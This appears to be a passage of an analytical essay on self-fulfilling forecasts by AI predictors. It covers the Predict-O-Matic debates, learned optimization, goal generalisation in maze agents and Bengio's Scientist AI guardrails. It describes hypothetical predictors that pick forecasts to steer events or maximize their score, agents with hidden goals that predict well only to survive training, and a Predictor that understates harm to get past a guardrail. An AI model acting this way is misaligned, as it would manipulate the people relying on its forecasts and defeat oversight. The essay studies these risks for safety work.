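No forecast can change what happened to the old banks, so the first three rules give the same answers on every training question and earn the same scores. Imitating people scores about as well if the people forecast well, since training on outcomes moves a model away from imitation only where human forecasters make systematic mistakes. For the new bank, imitation could produce almost any forecast, depending on who is imitated. An analyst who has thought about panics might say 60%, one who hasn't might say 30%, and one who is afraid of starting a run might say 5%.

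*Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same point about language models. A model's own predictions never influenced its training data, so training gives it no incentive to account for their influence. Training also gives it no incentive to ignore that influence, because the data contain no cases in which its prediction should have changed the world but didn't. The data contain many examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions, and presumably some accounts of banks that failed after someone else's alarming forecast. A forecaster can learn from these how depositors respond, but that doesn't determine how it will use the knowledge.

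### How score maximizing could emerge

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a story about this problem called "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". Its characters argue about a machine trained to predict anything, and Demski didn't mean any of them to be right. An intern worries that several different predictions might each come true if the machine announced them, so it will have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician points out that training only moves the machine's outputs toward what has already happened, so its predictions may cycle without ever settling on a self-fulfilling prophecy. An economist compares the training to a prediction market, where traders can profit by causing events that nobody else foresaw.

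*Predictors as Agents* argues that a powerful predictor will include its own predictions in its model of the world and look for ones that remain true after people hear them. There may be many of these, and the predictor will give the one that scores best. In the essay's example, a paranoid employee, Bob, asks the predictor about his colleague Alice. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her and she supports him. Since either prediction would come true, the predictor would choose the outcome that is easier to predict.

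The essay's author later withdrew this argument. Suppose the machine predicts a quarrel 70% of the time and a reconciliation 30% of the time, and each prediction comes true. New training data will then contain quarrels and reconciliations in the same proportions, so training creates no pressure to change the mix, even if reconciliations are easier to predict in detail. The proportions would depend on which pattern the machine initially learned more easily.

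That holds only if both prophecies are equally reliable. In a comment on a reply to Demski's story, Vanessa Kosoy gave an example in which a prediction of A comes true 99% of the time and a prediction of B always comes true. A machine that starts by predicting A and B equally often will see B happen 50.5% of the time. If it predicts B at that rate in the next round, B becomes slightly more common again. The share of A predictions halves about every 69 rounds, even though the machine does not model the effects of its predictions.

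In both examples, a machine keeps learning from events it has influenced. If developers stop training before the first forecast is published, neither process can occur, and any tendency to maximize the score would have to be in the network already.

A tendency to maximize its own score could exist in the forecaster as learned search, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 as learned optimization. Training might build a procedure inside the network that considers several answers, estimates how well each would score, and gives the best one. On past banks this procedure would produce honest forecasts, so training would reinforce it. If the network also knew how depositors respond to its forecasts, the same procedure would answer 100% for the new bank. The network's behaviour would change only because its situation had changed, without it having to learn anything new.

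Nobody knows how likely training is to produce such a procedure. *Conditioning Predictive Models* compares several things a capable language model might be, including an agent that minimizes its own training loss, an agent with an unrelated goal that predicts well only to survive training, and a plain predictive model that outputs whatever its data source would probably show next. It compares them by how much information each needs beyond the good model of the world they all require. By this measure, prediction is a very simple goal, much simpler than satisfying human preferences. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect training on prediction to be less likely than most training to produce an agent with a hidden goal.

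The same comparison does little to separate a plain predictor from a loss-minimizing agent. Both can be described briefly once the model of the world exists, and Hubinger and colleagues expect them to differ only slightly in how they turn that model into answers. If simplicity decides between them, it could favour either.

If a model did select its predictions for accuracy, it would favor outcomes that are very hard to avoid. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a stock's price will fall. Every investor might prefer the price to rise, but anyone who hears the forecast is still better off selling, so the price falls. They don't assume that models will generally maximize accuracy, but they think it is plausible and could be dangerous.

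Even an agent that minimizes its loss might not answer 100%. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes such an agent as predicting what the training data would contain if the current question were part of training. Training outcomes were fixed before the forecaster saw the questions. An agent that assumed the new bank's outcome was also fixed would not expect its answer to affect the bank, and could well answer 30%.

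### Does a forecaster have to recognize itself?

A forecaster can answer 60% or 100% only if it connects the forecast that depositors will read with the answer it is working out. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argues that machine learning doesn't produce this connection by default, and calls its absence dualism. If the training data describe a machine called Predict-O-Matic, the machine will learn about it as it would about anything else, without connecting the description to itself.

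To predict its own next answer in detail, the machine would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. It also can't treat its answer as known while still working it out. Maxwell compares this with a stock analyst who is about to write that a share is overpriced. The analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell until the share was no longer overpriced, and looks for something to write that will still be true after publication. Prediction alone doesn't require this extra check, so a system that only predicts would answer 30% for the bank.

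Hubinger objected in the comments that training favours simple networks. Once a network has to model itself, it stores the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its picture of the world. A network that used the same machinery for both would be simpler, and would in effect recognize itself. Maxwell replied that training data usually contain little about the network being trained, so there may be no second copy to merge. *Conditioning Predictive Models* takes a middle position, arguing that learning to predict text gives a model little reason at first to learn about its own situation, but that this knowledge would eventually improve its predictions.

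Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, at first thought training would favour machines that look for self-fulfilling prophecies, but the two of them were imagining different kinds of training. Finnveden had in mind a machine trained on what happens after it makes each prediction, and agreed that dualism was likely for a machine trained on fixed records.

Maxwell offered a prize to the first commenter who could clearly explain how things might still go wrong, and Bunthut won it. In Bunthut's example, the machine has only a crude theory that the box on its owner's desk makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box is the machine itself, though the machine's theory need not include this fact. When the owner asks whether some digital records will survive for a century, the machine predicts the box's answer, the owner's reaction and the consequences, then gives an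 answer that confirms the theory.

The same thing could happen in the bank run described earlier, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. A forecaster that believed the bank's published forecasts were always the most alarming ones possible would expect depositors to read 90%. It would correctly conclude that the chance of failure was 90% and forecast that. A forecaster with the opposite belief would say 10%. An arbitrary belief about which forecasts get published can therefore determine the bank's chance of failure, even if the forecaster isn't trying to score well.

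Self-recognition is also unnecessary. In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell describes a machine that is told its latest forecast each time someone repeats the question. For the original bank, its forecast would start at 30%, rise to 45% once it was told that depositors had read 30%, and continue toward 60%. Repeated retraining had the same effect, but this machine needs no retraining. Maxwell adds that a machine might also foresee this process and forecast 60% immediately.

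None of these routes leads to 100%. A forecaster that expected depositors to read 100% would put the chance of failure at 80%, which contradicts the forecast it expected. Only a forecast of 60% matches the chance of failure it would produce. So if a forecaster just describes what will happen, learning about its own influence should move it from 30% toward 60%. To reach 100%, it would have to choose its answer for how well it will score or how closely the outcome will match it, and knowing about its influence doesn't by itself give it a reason to do that. The ideal predictor discussed earlier, which answers as if it didn't know that the outcome depended on its output, would stay at 30%.

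### How earlier training shapes later goals

Several rules can also fit the same training record outside forecasting. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simple case with small agents that learned to find objects in mazes. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross would have earned the same reward in training whether it learned to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses.

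Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one goal each and another 96 on two goals in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, using every pair from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. The set included a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, though nothing in the training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single number for how much an agent seemed to value it. In about 90% of the pairs they had held back, these numbers correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

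Shape usually mattered more than colour. Agents often kept their goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second stage didn't reward them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about whatever was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the two stages could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

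Training on past events rewards a forecaster for "describe the evidence" and "choose the answer that scores best" together, as the maze training did for the colour and shape of the red cross. The maze results suggest that which one the forecaster learns may depend on which the network picks up more easily and on what it learned beforehand. A language model that had learned to consult its grader while writing code might keep doing so after developers trained it on past events. This is only an analogy. The agents were tiny, reinforcement learning trained them to act and not to predict, and a habit of reasoning about scores is much more complicated to learn than a shape.

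### Asking what each forecast would cause

Developers could try to avoid depending on how a forecaster generalizes. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking it for the chance of failure in a world where nobody sees the forecast. An honest forecaster would say 30%, but developers would have to keep the number to themselves, since publishing it would raise the chance to 45%. A model might also infer from people ignoring a good forecaster that something unusual had happened in that world. To make the situation less strange, people could commit in advance to choosing at random whether to look at the forecast, and then ask about the case in which they don't. Even so, other AI systems might work out what the forecast would have been and act on it. Hubinger and colleagues end up preferring questions about worlds that contain no powerful AI.

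Bengio and colleagues would instead ask about every forecast that might be published. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a network called the Predictor, which gives the probability that a statement is true. They require it to answer questions such as "If a forecast of 30% were published, how likely would the bank be to fail?" For the original bank, the correct answer is 45% if the published forecast is 30%, 60% if it is 60%, and 80% if it is 100%. A separate program, the scaffold, looks for a forecast that equals the Predictor's answer for that forecast, and here finds 60%.

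When several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. In the bank run example, it could publish 10%. Choosing this way still steers events, which was Heitzig's concern, but people can inspect how the choice is made. When no forecast is self-consistent, as in the hospital example, the scaffold can choose the one that comes closest to being so.

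Scientist AI is also meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people. Its training data would distinguish facts, such as a measured temperature, from acts of communication. If a columnist warned about a bank, the data would record the fact that the columnist wrote the warning. Developers could then ask whether the bank will fail rather than what a columnist would say about it.

The Predictor could still influence events through its answers to these questions. A Predictor that chose its answers for their effects could say that the bank was certain to fail if 100% were published, and deny that 60% was self-consistent. The scaffold would then publish 100%. The proposal therefore depends on how developers train the Predictor.

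### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues require the training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers must not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its published answers cause or might cause. The rule covers the training objective, the way each update is calculated, and the choice of which version to keep. If outcomes become known after release, developers can add them to the data for a later Predictor but can't use them to grade the current one. In his 2025 talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio also ruled out rewarding a model for reducing errors that it predicts it will make after release.

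*The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make that happen. If no part of the training rewards predictions for their effects, training gives a Predictor no reason to behave like the footballer.

The formal definition uses symmetry. An example is a marker that moves one step left or right along a line each turn. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast, provided the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is self-consistent, so requiring accuracy doesn't prevent the forecaster from steering the marker. It could lead the marker to position 10 by forecasting 75% whenever the marker was left of 10 and 25% whenever it was right of 10.

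Nothing about the past distinguishes left from right here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them as mirror images. If it leans right at position 5, it must lean equally far left at position −5. This symmetry rules out a Predictor that steers toward 10, which would lean right at both positions, but it allows one that steers toward zero. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, which they don't analyse. A particular bank's failure and survival are hardly mirror images, so the definition may offer little protection in that case.

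The paper requires the training process to satisfy the symmetry, but not each Predictor along the way, because a half-trained Predictor will break it through ordinary mistakes. It leaves open exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal ban on rewarding consequences.

Removing the reward for influence still leaves the four rules tied on past events. The paper also requires the training objective to have a single best solution, which is to give the correct Bayesian probability for every question the Predictor can receive, including questions about forecasts nobody has published. This requirement would separate the rules. A Predictor that lied about the effect of publishing 60% would get a worse training score than an honest one, whereas the two would tie in ordinary training on past events.

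This is a lot to require, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a forecast that was never published. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causes govern past and future events, so a Predictor can apply what it learns from the past to the future. They suggest training it on questions generated from causal models and on results from toy situations in which forecasts actually affect events. I think the toy situations are the most useful part of the proposal for ordinary forecasters, since even a few would give developers some evidence about which rule a forecaster follows.

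### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Training always stops before it reaches the best solution, so Bengio and colleagues also ask whether an imperfect Predictor could be dangerous. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how likely a specified harm would be if the answer were released and if it were withheld. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by too much, the system withholds it.

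Suppose the specified harm is the bank's failure. If no forecast is published, the chance of failure is 30%. Publishing a forecast of 60% multiplies the odds of failure by 3.5, and publishing 100% multiplies them by about 9.3. A guardrail that blocked any forecast that more than doubled the odds would withhold both, including the honest forecast of 60%. To get 100% published, a Predictor would have to misreport the bank's prospects and also understate the harm of releasing the forecast.

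Larger harms would take many more such errors. Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and suppose that seriously harming 100 healthy users would take 100 wrongly approved messages to each, or 10,000 errors in total. If 1% of otherwise similar Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. In his talk, Bengio makes the same argument using the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, a random player's chance of finding a winning sequence is about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

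A good forecaster is also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds one anyway because the score guides it there. The argument therefore needs a second part, which is that nothing guides training toward the dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues combine the two parts in a bound:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they sort all possible Predictors into bands with similar training scores. R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. If at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous in each band, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

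The proof is short because it only applies the two limits to each band and adds up the results. Showing that C and R are small is harder. Bengio and colleagues assume that C is limited, argue informally that both numbers should be small, and say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also assume that nobody chose the data or the Predictor's starting assumptions to steer it, and that the guardrail would keep even an ideal Predictor's total risk within an acceptable limit.

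They offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that training leaves dangerous Predictors rare: with enough computation, a Predictor approaches the correct probabilities and becomes as safe as those probabilities would make it. Another objection is that a network may contain knowledge that its outputs don't show. They reply that the Predictor must use explicit statements in its reasoning, and that its probabilities for these statements feed into its answer. They accept that this only partly solves the problem.

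None of this covers the language models that researchers have so far trained to forecast. Bengio and colleagues would not start from an existing language model, which has already learned from ordinary text full of people pursuing goals.

### One rule behind all the errors

The figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ assumes that the errors occur independently. But a network's answers all come from the same parameters, so a single rule can affect thousands of answers. A rule such as "understate the risk whenever the question concerns this harm" would produce all 10,000 errors. If one Predictor in a million followed that rule, at least one in a million would be dangerous, however many errors the harm required.

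Bengio and colleagues reply that causing the harm takes a particular pattern of wrong answers, whether the errors come from a search procedure inside the network or from ordinary mistakes, and they argue that this pattern is rare among Predictors with similar scores. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because how rare a pattern is depends on how networks produce it, just as ten thousand heads in a row would be extremely unlikely with a fair coin but certain with a two-headed one.

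An appendix to the paper goes further. It bounds the dangerous fraction within a band by

e^(K + M + ln N − dΨ)

Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how quickly dangerous patterns become rarer as that number grows. N is the number of patterns that would cause the harm. M measures how much more common dangerous Predictors are among real untrained networks than in an idealized, evenly spread population, and K measures how much training can add to that. The argument works if dΨ is much larger than the other terms combined.

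If a single rule caused all the errors, M or K would be large in this formula, or Ψ would be small. Bengio and colleagues say that dΨ can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions shared by many Predictors with the same score, which is roughly what a common habit would produce. They define the difficulty of causing a harm by the number of independent errors it needs, which could be very small under a single rule. They expect K to grow only with this number and not with the vast number of possible questions, but they don't prove this or estimate any of these quantities for a real network. To reconcile a fraction of one in a million with a baseline of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, M and K together would have to come to about 46,000.

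So the very small probabilities no longer follow if one simple rule can cause all the errors. The bound is still true, but it may be useless, since a large enough C makes it greater than one.

Bengio and colleagues have a better defence in the training objective. They require training to give real weight to questions about harm, so a rule that consistently understated harm would lower the Predictor's score, and training would tend to remove it, however simple it was. This defence works against any rule that makes mistakes on the training questions, but not against one that makes mistakes only on other questions.

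Choosing the answer with the best expected score is a rule of the second kind for a forecaster trained only on past events. It's short to describe, gives good answers on every training question, and goes wrong only once forecasts affect events. Training might therefore strengthen the rule because it is useful, not through an accidental correlation, and this is the case where the rarity argument is weakest. The rule needn't cause any particular harm, since it favours predictability, but it would distort forecasts about many banks in the same way. The training that Bengio and colleagues describe would penalize it only if the questions included enough cases in which forecasts affect events.

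They also suggest how to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it, because the search might have missed them. Researchers can't run this test yet, because Bengio and colleagues report no trained Predictor, the method for labelling the training data exists only as a list of requirements, and nobody has shown such a system working at scale.
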